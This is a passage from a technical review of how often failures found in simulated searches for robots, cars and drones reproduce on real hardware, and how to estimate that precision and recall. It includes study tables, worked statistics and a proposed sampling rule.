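Fremont and colleagues therefore measured the parameters on the track and simulated the runs again with the measured values. This removes the staging error in those parameters from the comparison. If the new simulation agrees with the track and the old one did not, staging error probably caused the original mismatch, and the run provides little evidence about the original candidate because the team didn't test exactly that scenario. If the new simulation and the track still disagree, the cause is more likely to be the simulator or variability in the car. Repeating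 the simulation shows how much the outcome varies in the simulator, which helps to separate those two causes. The method can't correct for anything outside the three parameters, such as the grip of the road surface or a delay in the sensors.

A team can also use the measured parameters to score each run in two ways. Comparing the track result with the scenario the team meant to stage gives the precision of the whole process, including the crew's errors. The team needs this figure to decide whether to pay for another round of track tests. Comparing the result with the scenario the team actually staged tests the simulator alone, which is what an engineer needs when repairing it.

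Sohail and colleagues simulated their rover on a large oval track but tested the real one on a U-shaped track with tighter turns, to see whether their results held on another layout. This makes a mismatch hard to interpret. If a test passes on the simulated oval and fails on the real U-shaped track, the simulator may be wrong about the rover, or the rover may have had less room to recover. Simulating the U-shaped track as well would have helped to distinguish between these explanations.

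### What the track day cost

The track tests took eight people one day. At eight hours each, that is 64 person-hours, or 2.8 per run. It comes to 12.8 person-hours for each of the five unsafe runs among the predicted failures, and 32 for each of the two scenarios confirmed as failures.

These figures leave out the digital twin, the scenario program and the time spent on the search. The twin may well have cost more than the track day, although a team can reuse it for other searches on the same track. Any comparison with people testing the car directly depends on how the twin's cost is divided among those searches.

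On the other hand, 15 of the 23 runs tested simulated passes, which the team did not expect to fail. If each run took an equal share of the day, the eight runs of simulated failures took about 22 person-hours, or 11 per confirmed scenario. A team that skipped the simulated passes would probably save slightly less than the other 42 person-hours, since the crew has to bring out the car and set up the dummy either way. It would also lose the study's only evidence about missed failures, which came from those runs.

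### Do later robot studies report as much?

Sohail and colleagues come close to a complete study. They tested a LeoRover, a small wheeled robot that follows a taped track using a neural network, which turns each camera image into a speed and a turning rate. They searched for patterns of visual noise that drive the rover off the track. A pattern consists of up to ten small circles covering less than 10% of the image, and the same pattern has to work across many views. The search scored each pattern by how far it shifted the network's steering on 51 representative images and by how few pixels it changed, without simulating any driving. The team then drove the simulated rover twice with each of the 600 resulting patterns.

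For the physical tests they chose 60 patterns, half of which had made the simulated rover leave the track and half of which had not. They spread the failures across short, medium and long times to failure, and the passes across small, medium and large numbers of changed pixels. The real rover made one run with each pattern. Because each pattern had two simulated runs, Sohail and colleagues compared both with the same physical run, which gives 120 comparisons:

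| | Left the real track | Stayed on the real track |
|---|---|---|
| **Left the simulated track** | 58 | 3 |
| **Stayed on the simulated track** | 28 | 31 |

The precision is 95% and the recall is 67%. Both figures rest on only 60 physical runs, so they are less certain than 120 comparisons would suggest. The precision is also easier to reach than it looks, because 43 of the 60 patterns (72%) drove the real rover off the track.

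The recall of 67% is unweighted. Weighting raises it, because simulated failures made up half of the physical sample but about 70% of the patterns in the median run of the search. With s = 0.70, p = 58/61 and q = 28/59, the formula gives a recall of about 82%. This figure is also rough, because 70% is a median over 30 runs and the team did not choose the patterns at random within each half of the sample. In the pedestrian study, weighting cut recall from 83% to 16%, because simulated failures were far rarer in the full set than in the sample. The two weighted figures are not directly comparable, because the rover's set contains only patterns that the search had kept because they disturbed the steering, whereas the pedestrian set contains every scenario simulated.

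Sohail and colleagues explain that the physical tests were slow because somebody had to set up each run, reset the rover and watch the battery. After every recharge, the rover also had to complete two clean laps before testing resumed. They do not report how many hours this took, so the time spent per confirmed failure is unknown.

One drone study describes its search well but has no evidence on recall. *Uncovering Failures in Cyber-Physical System State Transitions* (2026) tested how a search-and-rescue drone switches between flight modes, for instance when a pilot tries to take over during take-off. Its tool, SaFUZZ, ran 11,160 simulated tests in 248 hours on one computer. The drone failed in 77 of these tests, and the tool grouped the failures into 11 distinct cases.

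1. The team and the drone's lead software architect inspected all 11 and rejected three as errors in SaFUZZ's own check for failures.
2. Two of the remaining eight were unsuitable for a flight test. One needed control over GPS signals, and the other risked a crash on landing.
3. The team flew the other six with a crew of two, and four showed the behaviour seen in simulation. In one of these the drone nearly crashed and the pilot had to step in.

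Precision is 4/6, or 67%, with a 95% interval from 22% to 96%. The team grouped the failures before flying, so the four confirmed cases are four distinct failures. The confirmed runs in the pedestrian and rover studies were not shown to be distinct in this way. Both unreproduced cases involved the geofence, a virtual boundary that the drone must not cross, so the team suspected the simulator's model of it. The team did not fly any of the scenarios that passed in simulation. It reports the size of the crew and about seven or eight hours spent building the failure check, but no total for the labour.

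Other robot studies omit different steps. Hickok's paired runs, for example, involved no search. *ROBOGATE* (2026) searches for failures in picking up and placing objects, but only in simulation, and acknowledges that its failure boundaries still need to be checked on a real robot.

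## How often do failures found in simulation happen on the real robot?

Nearly every simulated failure that researchers report testing on a real arm, legged robot or humanoid has also occurred on the hardware. But they have tested very few, and rarely chose them at random, so the published results don't show how often simulated failures reproduce in general. Some of the largest searches had no hardware trials.

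### Robot arms

RedVLA, the hazard-placing search by Zhang and colleagues that reached a violation rate of 95.5% with π0.5, covers 135 simulated risk scenarios. The hardware test covered only three tasks, in which Franka arms running π0 or π0.5 had to put a cup, a carrot or a pear on a bowl. Without a hazard, the robots completed these tasks more than 90% of the time. The team then laid a knife on the object to be picked up, or stood cups in the arm's path. Over ten trials per task, the robot grasped the knife or knocked over the cups more than 80% of the time.

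These hardware scenes appear to be hand-built. The tasks were new, and Zhang and colleagues describe placing the hazards but do not mention reusing any position the search found. The test therefore confirms two failure modes, grasping a dangerous object and hitting things on the way, but none of the 135 simulated scenarios, so RedVLA's precision is still unknown. A person could also have thought of both scenes without a simulator, since a gripper that closes on a pear with a knife lying on it will probably grab the knife.

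The 95.5% would be too high a target for hardware in any case, because each search stops as soon as the violation occurs, so some of the violations were partly luck. When Zhang and colleagues reran the finished π0.5 scenes on π0.5 in the simulator, the violation occurred in 59.3% of single trials, and at least once in five trials for 87.7% of scenes. Even if the real robot behaved exactly like the simulated one, a single hardware trial of each scene would reproduce the violation only about 59% of the time. A team can avoid part of this problem by running each candidate several more times in simulation before staging it on the real robot.

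Goel and colleagues tested their candidates on hardware. All four printed shapes made the robot fail more often, but one does not count as confirmed under the stricter thresholds.

A comparison with normal conditions is important for arms because a failure caused by a small set-up error can be mistaken for confirmation of a simulated one. *Your Robot Was Trained on a Lie* (2026) makes this comparison, although it isn't a scenario search. The researchers trained grasping policies on deliberately altered object models and tested them on a Franka arm alongside normally trained ones, in 360 trials with three objects. They warn that an error of a centimetre can shift the gripper to the wrong contact points and ruin a sound grasp. The normal policies succeeded in 93.3% of trials and the altered ones in 31.7%, so ordinary set-up errors alone can't explain the altered policies' failures.

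*ROBOGATE* has far more simulated failures but no hardware confirmation, so nobody knows how many of them would occur on a real arm. It tests a scripted pick-and-place controller rather than a learned policy. The first 20,000 simulations were spread evenly over properties such as friction, mass and the number of obstacles. Another 10,000 concentrated on conditions where the controller succeeded 30% to 70% of the time. In total, 12,851 of the 30,000 runs failed. Failures from the last 10,000 runs may well reproduce less reliably than the rest, because they lie close to the boundary between success and failure, where a small error in the simulated friction could change the result.

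### Legged robots and humanoids

Early searches for failures in walking robots were run only in simulation. *Adversarial joint attacks on legged robots* (2022) compared three ways to search for joint-motor disturbances that make a robot walk badly. The simulated four-legged body, Ant-v2, was vulnerable to these disturbances, but the two-legged Humanoid-v2 was robust. Both are standard test bodies for learning algorithms, so the results are little evidence of how any particular real robot would behave.

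*Rethinking Robustness Assessment* (2024) tested the four-legged robot ANYmal with a walking policy that had been used in the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, a competition held partly in caves and tunnels. The team trained a second policy, the adversary, to make the robot fall. The adversary could change the speed and turning commands and add errors of up to 3° to the robot's estimate of its orientation. This limit was realistic, since the team measured natural errors of almost 3° on flat indoor ground. The team also limited how quickly the adversary could change its output, because real sensor errors don't jump back and forth between extremes.

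With errors of up to 3°, the robot lost its balance both in simulation and on hardware, where the team stopped it before it hit the ground, but it stayed up in both when errors were limited to 2°. This is better evidence than a fall alone because the simulator also predicted roughly how large the error had to be. But the paper doesn't give the number of hardware runs, so we can't calculate a rate. It is also unclear how far the result applies to a fixed scenario, because the adversary reacts to the robot's state. If it did so on hardware, it could compensate for small differences between the simulated and real robots.

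The clearest count comes from *Not an Accident* (2026), which tested seven collision-avoidance filters on a humanoid. These filters are software that changes the robot's movement commands when part of its body gets too close to an obstacle. The researchers found failures in simulation for all seven filters, then randomly chose one case per filter and recreated it on the real robot, where all seven showed the same kind of failure. In their worked example, the real robot completed the unaltered version of the task, so the obstacle and set-up alone did not explain the collision.

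Seven confirmations out of seven give a 95% interval for precision of about 59% to 100%. The team considered only upper-body movements around static obstacles and drew the seven from a simple enumeration of cases with one obstacle, so the interval applies only to those cases. A separate, optimised search found 3,277 simulated failures (65.5% of its trials), but the team tried none of these on hardware. The tests also left out the software that a complete humanoid would use to locate itself and nearby obstacles. Errors in that software could prevent some of these failures or cause others.

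### An earlier test with a model car

Dawson, Parashar and Fan (2024), in *RADIUM*, reported transfer to hardware before most of the work on VLAs, but with a different kind of robot. They tested a car one tenth of full size that used a depth camera to avoid other vehicles. Their search draws the test conditions φ at random, with a probability proportional to

p₀(φ) × exp(−[J* − J(φ)]₊)

where

- p₀(φ) is how likely the conditions are in ordinary use,
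- J(φ) is how badly the simulated run went,
- J* is the level at which a run counts as a failure.

The second factor shrinks as a run falls further short of failure, and roughly levels off once the run fails. The search therefore favours failures in fairly likely conditions, whereas an optimiser that only maximises J may settle on one very unlikely case. Dawson and colleagues argue that the randomness also keeps the search out of narrow regions where a failure occurs only because of a quirk in the simulator. This is plausible, because a slight change in the conditions would end such a failure. They did not test it by comparing the method's precision on hardware with that of an ordinary optimiser.

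The paper shows the real car crashing in the worst predicted failure scenario, but does not report how many other predicted failures were tried. A single crash is weak evidence because the car often failed without any search. It failed in 5 of 20 hardware runs (25%) under conditions drawn at random from p₀, so a random scenario would have had about a one in four chance of appearing to confirm the prediction. The failure rate in simulation was only 4.4%. If the true rate on hardware were also 4.4%, five or more failures in 20 runs would happen about once in 700 tries, so the simulator clearly underestimated the failure rate.

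Retraining provides some indirect evidence that at least some of the predicted failures also occur on the real car. The car failed in 5 of 20 runs before the team retrained the policy on those failures, and in 1 of 20 afterwards. If the predictions had all been artefacts of the simulator, retraining on them would probably not have helped. However, even if retraining had no effect, a difference this large would arise by chance nearly one time in five.

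### The evidence in one table

| Study | System and search | Failures in simulation | Tried on hardware | How chosen | Trials per candidate | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goel and colleagues | Arm policies; an optimiser bends object shapes | not reported | 4 shapes | not reported | 20 or 40 | Failure rate rose for all 4; 3 of 4 pass stricter thresholds |
| Zhang and colleagues | VLAs on an arm; the search moves a hazard | 135 scenarios, violation in up to 95.5% of episodes | no candidates described; 3 new tasks with hazards | apparently by hand | 10 per task | Violation in over 80%; confirms failure modes only |
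| *ROBOGATE* | Scripted arm controller; even sampling, then sampling near the failure boundary | 12,851 | none | – | – | Precision unknown |
| *Adversarial joint attacks* | Simulated walking bodies; three search methods | not reported | none reported | – | – | Precision unknown |
| *Rethinking Robustness Assessment* | Four-legged robot; learned adversary | not reported | number not reported | disturbances the team could reproduce on hardware | not reported | Lost balance at 3° and not at 2°, as in simulation |
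| *Not an Accident*, enumeration | Collision filters on a humanoid | at least 7 | 7 | at random, one per filter, from upper-body cases with static obstacles | not reported | 7 of 7 reproduced |
| *Not an Accident*, optimised search | Same | 3,277 | none | – | – | Precision unknown |
| Dawson and colleagues | Model car; random sampling weighted towards likely failures | not reported | at least 1 | worst predicted failure | not reported | Crashed |

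Only two of these studies report both the number of candidates tried and the result for each. Together, they confirmed 11 out of 11 candidates under a lenient threshold. This can't be treated as a precision of 100%, because it combines four printed objects and seven situations involving a humanoid's arms, which came from separate lists of candidates.

The drone team that used SaFUZZ accounted for all of its findings and flew the six that it could, but only four reproduced. With such small numbers, the difference between 11 out of 11 and 4 out of 6 could be chance, which would produce a gap this large about one time in nine. We would also expect this difference if precision falls when a team tests every failure it can instead of a selection. The pedestrian study by Fremont and colleagues confirmed both of its hand-picked simulated failures, which fits this pattern but adds little evidence.

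### Why published precision is probably too high

Researchers test the scenarios that are easiest to stage on hardware. *Not an Accident* reports that the simulation benchmark it used had a properly tested method for transferring only upper-body movements to a real robot, that several obstacles moving at exact speeds would have been hard to recreate, and that a collision or sudden stop could have irreparably damaged a $50,000 robot. The ANYmal team left out pushes because it could not accurately reproduce the simulated forces on the real robot, and it tested on flat ground for safety. In simulation, its adversary had also learned to turn the robot at the edge of some stairs before making it fall, but there is no hardware evidence about that failure.

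These are good reasons, but the easy scenarios are likely to be the ones the simulator gets right. It only has to place a stationary obstacle correctly once, whereas it has to get a moving obstacle's position right at every moment. A stumble on stairs depends on contact forces, which physics engines often get wrong.

An invented example shows how large the effect could be. Suppose a search returns 1,000 candidates:

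- 600 involve static obstacles, and 90% of these are real failures.
- 250 involve moving obstacles, and 40% are real.
- 150 can't be staged at all.

A team that tests only static obstacles will report a precision of about 90%, but the actual precision across all the candidates that could be staged is (540 + 100) / 850, or 75%.

Choosing the clearest cases has a similar effect if severe failures reproduce more often than marginal ones. Dawson and colleagues did this when they showed their worst predicted failure. RedVLA's hardware scenes may also have been clearer than its simulated ones. The violation occurred in more than 80% of hardware trials, compared with 59% when the team reran the optimised π0.5 scenes in simulation. The tasks and hazards differed, so this is only weak evidence.

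Failed reproductions can also go unpublished. Suppose that true precision is 50%, that many teams each try three candidates, and that a team publishes its hardware results only if at least two reproduce. The average published precision would be 75%. If teams published only when all three reproduced, every published precision would be 100%, and seven out of eight teams would omit their hardware trials. The actual size of this effect is a guess because unpublished results can't be counted. The drone and rover studies both describe candidates that the team tried and failed to reproduce, but none of the studies in the table does, which may be a sign of selective publication.

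Staging a scene inaccurately or running too few trials can lower measured precision by making a real failure look unreproduced. These errors offset part of the upward bias when a study reports every attempt, but not when a team adjusts a scene until the robot fails and reports only the final version, because the adjustment makes confirmation more likely and the earlier attempts go unreported. On balance, published precision is more likely to be too high than too low.

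### Demonstrations that a failure is possible

Researchers can fairly reply that they never meant to estimate a rate. Much of this work responds to sceptics who think simulated failures are artefacts, and one physical failure is enough to show that some are not. In security research, a single working example is normally enough to justify fixing a weakness. *Not an Accident* sets out to show that failures exist for each filter, and it acknowledges that it cannot estimate how common they are for an arbitrary task and environment. Testing a random sample of a hundred candidates in such a study would put an expensive robot at risk to measure something the team was not trying to measure.

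This reply is right about what the studies set out to do, but their results are hard to use for judging a different list of failures. A small demonstration supports the claim that some simulated failures are real, but the summaries are often broader. *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*, for instance, concludes that weaknesses identified in simulation do reflect the controller's weaknesses in the real world, which a reader could easily take to mean most of them, or nearly all. An engineer with 3,277 simulated failures and time to examine 50 needs to know whether 90% or 20% are likely to be real, and a demonstration that a few are real doesn't provide that estimate.

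### A sampling rule that would give a usable estimate

The main requirement is that the team decides which candidates to try by a random draw from a fixed list, and reports all of them. In practice:

1. Finish the search, group near-duplicates, and fix the list before any hardware trial.
2. Mark the candidates that can't be staged, with reasons, and count them.
3. Divide the rest into groups that may reproduce at different rates, such as static and moving obstacles, and draw at random within each group.
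4. Stage every candidate drawn. If one proves impossible, record it and take the next in the random order.
5. Mix in trials of the normal scene during the same sessions, and report every result.

The team then weights each group by its share of the list:

precision = Σ w_g × p_g

where w_g is the share of the stageable candidates that belong to group g, and p_g is the share of the tested candidates in that group that the team confirmed.

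In the invented list of 1,000, suppose the team tries 30 candidates with static obstacles and confirms 27, then tries 20 with moving obstacles and confirms 8. The raw confirmation rate is 35 out of 50, or 70%. Weighting the two rates by the number of candidates of each type gives (600 × 0.9 + 250 × 0.4) / 850, or 75%. The 150 candidates that can't be staged could all be real failures or all be false alarms, so the precision of the whole list is between 64% and 79%, before allowing for sampling error. Publishing that range is more honest than assuming the 150 resemble the others.

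The uncertainty in a precision estimate depends much more on the number of candidates tried on hardware than on the length of the list. If a simple random sample of 50 gives a precision of 60%, the 95% interval runs from about 46% to 72%. With a sample of 100, it runs from about 50% to 69%. These intervals are nearly the same for a list of 1,000 and for all 12,851 of ROBOGATE's failures, so a search that finds more failures does not need a bigger hardware sample.

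For a fixed number of hardware runs, trying many candidates once usually gives a better estimate of the average failure rate than trying a few many times. Suppose half the candidates fail 90% of the time on the robot and the other half 10% of the time, for an average of 50%. Running 100 candidates once each gives an estimate that is typically off by about 5 percentage points. Running ten candidates ten times each gives one that is off by about 13, because a sample of ten can easily include too many of one kind. However, a single trial can't show whether an individual candidate is a real failure, and the team still has to subtract the nominal failure rate from the average. Repeats also make more sense when building the scene takes most of the work, as it does with 3D-printed objects.

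*MANIGUARD* (2026), which compares ordinary simulated and physical runs, takes the second approach. It uses one fixed physical scene for each of two families of tasks. It runs each policy 30 times in the original scene, 15 times with a different-looking target object and 15 times with the objects moved. This allows a reasonable comparison of success rates for those scenes. The same design would reveal almost nothing about a list of candidate failures, since it would cover only two of them.

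### Why the figure may not hold on another robot

Precision depends on how good the policy is, even if the simulator stays the same. Let

- h be the share of simulated scenarios in which the real robot would fail,
- r be the chance that the simulator shows a failure in one of those scenarios,
- f be the chance that it shows a failure in a scenario that is safe on the real robot.

Then

precision = h × r / (h × r + (1 − h) × f)

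Suppose a simulator flags 60% of the scenarios that would really fail (r) and 5% of those that would succeed (f). If a weak policy would really fail in 20% of scenarios (h), precision is 75%. If a better policy would fail in only 2%, precision drops to about 20%, because the simulator produces far fewer true alarms and slightly more false ones. A team that measures precision early in development can therefore expect it to fall as the policy improves, even if the simulator doesn't change. A scenario search that steers towards failures raises h by finding weak spots in the policy, but it can also raise f by finding weak spots in the simulator.

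Different robots also fail in different ways. In ROBOGATE's simulations, a Franka arm with a two-fingered gripper dropped the object 2,739 times, while all 2,568 failures of a UR5e arm with a suction gripper were missed grasps. If a team found that 90% of the Franka's simulated drops also happened on the real robot, it still wouldn't know how many of the UR5e's missed grasps would, because the simulator might model friction well and suction badly.

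Changing the simulator and tasks can completely change the list of candidate failures. ROBOGATE reports that the same trained VLA succeeded in 97.65% of runs on the LIBERO benchmark and in none of 68 industrial scenarios in another simulator. The tasks also differed, so the gap is not evidence that either simulator is wrong. A search over those 68 scenarios would return every one as a candidate, so its precision would equal the policy's failure rate on them on the real robot.

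Agreement can vary between tasks even on one robot. *LocoManiLab* (2026) compared three policies on a Unitree G1 humanoid, with 20 simulated and 10 hardware trials for each policy and task. The overall ranking was the same in both settings, but two policies swapped places on a cup-carrying task. With ten hardware trials, that may be chance. The simulated and real versions of each policy were also trained on different demonstrations. That is acceptable when comparing designs, but a scenario that makes one trained version fail may not make another fail. Some failures do carry over between policies. In RedVLA's simulations, hazard scenes tuned on other policies worked on π0.5 about as often as those tuned on π0.5 itself, probably because an object in the gripper's path is a problem for any policy that takes a similar path.

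A team that changes the robot, the policy, the simulator or the search method should therefore draw a new sample, but a small one can be enough to detect a large drop in precision. Suppose precision was 90% before the change and the team tries 20 new candidates. If precision is still 90%, the chance of 14 or fewer confirmations is about 1%. If it has fallen to 50%, that chance is about 98%.

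## How many real failures does the simulation miss?

Recall, the share of real failures that a search flags, depends on which scenarios count. Suppose a search varies only the positions of objects. On the real robot, 30 positions cause a failure and the search flags 24 of them, so recall is 80%. If the team also counts changes in lighting, which cause another 30 real failures, the same search has a recall of 24/60, or 40%. A recall figure therefore needs a description of the scenarios it covers. For example, the 61% recall from Hickok's paired runs of a desktop arm applies to 45 layouts of 40 household objects in one room, with fixed lighting and a fixed camera.

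Few studies try simulated passes on hardware. Those that do have found many real failures that the simulator did not show.

### Three places where a failure can be lost

Three things have to happen before a simulated search leads a team to confirm a real failure:

- The simulator has to reproduce the failure when it runs that scenario.
- The search has to run that scenario, or one close enough to show the same failure.
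- The team has to choose the resulting candidate for a hardware trial.

Let e, r and s be the shares of real failures that get through these steps, each measured among the failures that got through the step before. Then

share of real failures confirmed = e × r × s

Suppose the set contains 100 real failures, with e = 0.7, r = 0.6 and s = 0.5. The simulator can reproduce 70 of them, the search reaches 42 of those, and the team tries 21 on the robot. The team therefore confirms about a fifth of the real failures (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.21), although no step loses more than half.

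Recall counts every failure the search flagged, whether or not anyone tried it, so in this example it is e × r, or 42%. The team can return to the 21 flagged failures it did not try, but it has no record of the 58 that the search missed. A longer search can find some of these, but only by raising r. Even an exhaustive search would raise recall only to 70%, because the simulator cannot reproduce the remaining 30 failures.

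A team can estimate e by starting from failures that have already happened on the robot. *Real-to-Sim Robot Policy Evaluation with Gaussian Splatting Simulation of Soft-Body Interactions* (2025) replayed 917 real episodes of packing a toy, routing a rope and pushing a T-shaped block. Each replay started with the simulated objects placed as in the real episode, then repeated the robot's recorded commands. The outcomes usually matched. In toy packing, most mismatches were real failures that succeeded in simulation, probably because the simulator simplifies contact or friction. A simulated search would miss these failures. With the T-shaped block, more of the mismatches were real successes that failed in simulation, which would lower precision instead.

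Replaying a real robot's recorded commands in simulation tests the simulated physics but not the simulated camera images. If glare made a real arm reach for the wrong place, the recorded commands would send the simulated arm there too, and the replay would reproduce the failure. But a search would still miss it, because the glare would be absent from the images the policy receives in the simulator. The team should therefore also let the policy control the simulated robot in the rebuilt scene.

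### Recall was lowest for the best policy

Hickok's study gives a fairly direct estimate of e for ordinary benchmark layouts, because no search could skip one, although e could be different for the scenarios that an optimiser seeks out. The overall recall of 61% also hides large differences between the five policies. The totals for each policy are enough to calculate its own recall:

| Policy | Failures on the robot | Of these, also failed in simulation | Recall | Failure rate in simulation |
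|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol agent | 16 of 45 | 6 | 38% | 16% |
| Galaxea 0.5 | 21 of 45 | 10 | 48% | 33% |
| GR00T N1.7 | 34 of 45 | 17 | 50% | 44% |
| π0.5 | 37 of 45 | 22 | 59% | 51% |
| MolmoAct2 | 38 of 45 | 34 | 89% | 76% |

The agent in the top row is a language model that writes code to control the arm and uses Galaxea 0.5 for grasping. The other four are VLAs.

The last column shows the recall to expect if the simulated failures were assigned to layouts at random. MolmoAct2's recall of 89% is less impressive given that random assignment would yield 76%. A policy that fails on almost every layout in simulation will necessarily fail there on most of the layouts where it fails on hardware. For GR00T N1.7, the simulator did little better than random, and chance alone would produce a result at least as good about one time in six. Over all five policies, the simulator identified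 89 of the 146 real failures, while random assignment would have identified about 72, or 49%.

Recall was lower for each better policy, though the figure for the best one is uncertain because it rests on only 16 failures (95% interval 18% to 61%). A plausible reason for the pattern is that the VLAs learned the benchmark's tasks from simulated demonstrations alone. Training in a simulator can remove only the failures that occur there, so the failures that remain are increasingly ones the simulator does not reproduce. If so, a team should expect recall, like precision, to fall as its policy improves.

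The light plastic bin explains only part of the gap. Across the five policies, the real robot failed 47 more times than the simulated one, and the two bin tasks account for 24 of these extra failures. Placing one object next to another accounts for 11, moving an object in a given direction for 10, and placing an object between two others for 2. Hickok also shrank many of the larger objects in the simulator to between 70% and 90% of their real size, which may have made them easier to grasp and place.

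Randomness in the policies lowers measured recall, as it does precision. If a layout makes the robot fail half the time, both in simulation and in reality, a single simulated run will miss half of the real failures. Hickok's 61% therefore probably understates how many failures the simulator can reproduce. A team can measure this effect without a robot by running every scenario twice in simulation and counting how many failures from the first run recur in the second.

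On the other hand, recall would be lower if a failure counted as caught only when the robot failed in the same way in simulation. In a separate comparison, Hickok trained one policy on real data and another on simulated data, and tested each in its own setting on 906 matched episodes. On the spatial tasks, both policies failed in 144 episodes, but in only 47% of those did they fail in the same broad way (wrong object, bad grasp or bad placement). Some of the disagreement is due to the policies' different training rather than the simulator.

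### A limit that needs no paired runs

Many studies report a simulated and a real success rate without matching individual runs. These rates still put an upper limit on recall, because a simulator cannot catch more failures than it produces:

recall ≤ failure rate in simulation / failure rate on the robot

If both failure rates come from the same set of scenarios, the share of hardware failures that the simulation catches can't exceed the simulated failure rate divided by the hardware failure rate. For Hickok's runs this limit is 99/146, or 68%, not far above the actual 61%. For the model car that Dawson and colleagues tested, which failed in 4.4% of simulated runs and 25% of hardware runs, the limit is about 18%.

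*R2S-EGO* (2026), which turns sparse recordings of a real place into a simulated training scene, gives a more extreme case. The researchers trained humanoid robots for a task involving a chair, using either their own scene or one from an older method, and tested five policies from each. Policies trained in the older scene succeeded in 87.2% of simulated episodes but only 10% of real trials. Those trained in the new scene succeeded in 97.6% of simulated episodes and 82.5% of real trials. The new scene produced far better policies, but recall is at most about 14% in both cases (12.8/90 and 2.4/17.5), because the simulated failure rate fell along with the real one. These limits are rough, since each real success rate comes from 40 trials and the simulated and real episodes were not matched. But a more realistic simulator does not guarantee better recall once the policy has trained in it.

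### Safe in simulation, unsafe on the robot

*MANIGUARD* tests whether a Franka arm can complete household tasks without breaking safety rules, such as not dropping or toppling anything. Its hardware study compares three policies on two tasks: taking an object out of clutter and opening a cabinet drawer with objects in the way. Each policy is tested on each task in original scenes and in altered ones, where the target looks different or objects have been moved. This gives twelve matched conditions, each with 30 runs in simulation and 30 on the robot. The table totals the violations across the three policies.

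| | Violations in simulation | Violations on the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Clutter, original scene | 0 of 90 | 4 of 90 |
| Clutter, altered scenes | 0 of 90 | 53 of 90 |
| Drawer, original scene | 27 of 90 | 29 of 90 |
| Drawer, altered scenes | 19 of 90 | 37 of 90 |

The simulated and real runs were not paired, but this doesn't matter for the clutter task, where the simulator produced no violations and so caught none of the 57 real ones. For the drawer task, it caught at most 34 of 66 (52%), which assumes that every simulated violation within a condition matched a real one.

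Running more simulations of the clutter task would probably not have helped. In *MANIGUARD*'s main benchmark, seven policies attempted 55 clutter tasks under five conditions, three times each, and none of these 5,775 simulated runs broke a rule. The simulator may handle crowded objects too gently. The scoring may also be responsible, because software judged the simulated runs and a person, who may have been stricter, judged the real ones. In either case, a search using this simulator and scoring would have found no failures.

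*MANIGUARD* concludes that simulation predicts which policy is safer but not how unsafe it is. It ranks the policies by the share of runs that complete the task without a violation. On that measure, simulation and hardware ranked the three policies in the same order for both tasks, in both the original and the altered scenes, with a correlation of 0.88 over the twelve conditions. For the violation rate alone, the correlation was 0.09, so the simulated rate gave almost no information about the real one.

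### Predicting failures from edited photographs

Physics simulators often render scenes poorly, so they can miss failures caused by what the robot sees. Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Red Teaming*, avoid simulating the scene at all. Their method, RoboART, edits real camera images and checks whether the policy finds the result unfamiliar:

1. An image-editing model changes photographs from the start of ordinary episodes, for example by adding a rubbish bin or colouring the light blue. It makes four versions of each, and a vision-language model picks the best or rejects them all.
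2. The policy processes each edited image, and RoboART records the policy's internal representation of it, a long list of numbers.
3. An anomaly score measures how far this representation is from those of the most similar ordinary images. For each pair the distance is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between the two representations, and the score averages it over the k nearest.
4. RoboART flags the image if its score exceeds a threshold τ. The team sets τ so that the share of ordinary images flagged matches the policy's nominal failure rate.

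The prediction for a condition f is then

predicted success rate = 1 − α_f

where α_f is the share of edited images that RoboART flags.

Majumdar and colleagues tested two grasping policies, each with a nominal success rate of about 65%, under twelve conditions: three colours of light, three colours of table background, four distracting objects, a person standing nearby and a different table height. For each condition, they edited 100 images to predict the success rate with RoboART, then ran each policy at least 20 times on the real arm, for over 500 trials. The mean difference between predicted and real success rates was 0.10 for the first policy and 0.19 for the second, and the rank correlations were 0.8 and 0.7. For the first policy, RoboART correctly predicted that changing the table height would lower the success rate much more than a person standing nearby. The real success rate fell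 to about 10% at the new height and hardly changed when a person stood nearby.

The larger error, 0.19, is probably not just noise in the hardware trials, although Majumdar and colleagues describe it as roughly within the range of that noise. With 20 trials per condition, even a perfect forecast would be off by up to 0.09 on average. The error of 0.10 is close to that, but 0.19 is about twice as large. The result also depends on k and on the number of ordinary images used for comparison. In the appendix, the first policy's mean error ranges from 0.10 to 0.23 across these settings, and the headline result uses the best one. If the team chose that setting after seeing the results for these twelve conditions, the error for new conditions would probably be larger.

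To calculate precision and recall, a team would need a cut-off for a failing condition, such as a success rate below half of normal, or about 32%. It would then count how many of the conditions predicted to fall below the cut-off really did. Majumdar and colleagues plot the rates for each condition without listing the values, so an exact count is not possible. An average error of 0.19 is more than half the distance between the normal rate and this cut-off, so the simulation could easily put some conditions on the wrong side. With only twelve conditions, one mistake also changes the results a lot. If four conditions truly fail, missing one lowers recall from 100% to 75%.

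RoboART cannot detect the effect of anything that does not change the image, such as an object's mass. It would have missed the effect of Hickok's lightweight bin, which a physics simulator could show if the bin's mass were set correctly. Majumdar and colleagues recommend simulation for such factors. The two methods should therefore miss different failures, and using both would probably catch more than either alone. RoboART also considers only the first image of each episode and only the conditions that somebody thought to list.

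### Trying a random sample of simulated passes

The most direct way to estimate recall is to pick simulated passes at random and try them on the robot. In *RoboBuilder* (2026), AI agents design robots that have to cross a course, first in simulation and then in reality. Of the 18 designs by one agent that crossed two levels of the simulated course, 6 failed on the real one, and 3 still failed after one round of redesign. *RoboBuilder* tested robot designs, not policies, but a test of policies could give a similar result, since 57 of Hickok's 126 simulated successes (45%) failed on the real arm. When misses are this common, a small sample is enough to reveal them. If a third of all simulated passes fail in reality, ten random trials have a 98% chance of including at least one failure.

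When misses are rare, the sample has to be much larger. The earlier invented search had about 24 real failures among its candidates and 960 simulated passes. If the team tries 50 random passes and none fails, as many as 56 of the 960 could be real failures (at 95% confidence), so recall could be as low as 30%. After 200 trials without a failure, recall would be at least 67%. To show that recall is at least 80%, the team would need about 335 trials without a failure, more than a third of all the passes.

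Some failures in the sample will have nothing to do with the scenario. If the robot fails in 5% of runs wherever the objects are, the team would estimate 48 missed failures among the 960 passes, even though no scenario made failure more likely. The team can repeat each scenario that passed in simulation but failed on hardware, and compare its failure rate with the nominal rate to see whether the scenario contributed to the failure.

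A team that already tests its robot in ordinary conditions can get some of this information without extra hardware time by simulating each tested layout afterwards and pairing the results. The resulting recall applies to ordinary conditions, which may be easier to simulate than the scenarios that a search explores.

### Checking against failures in use

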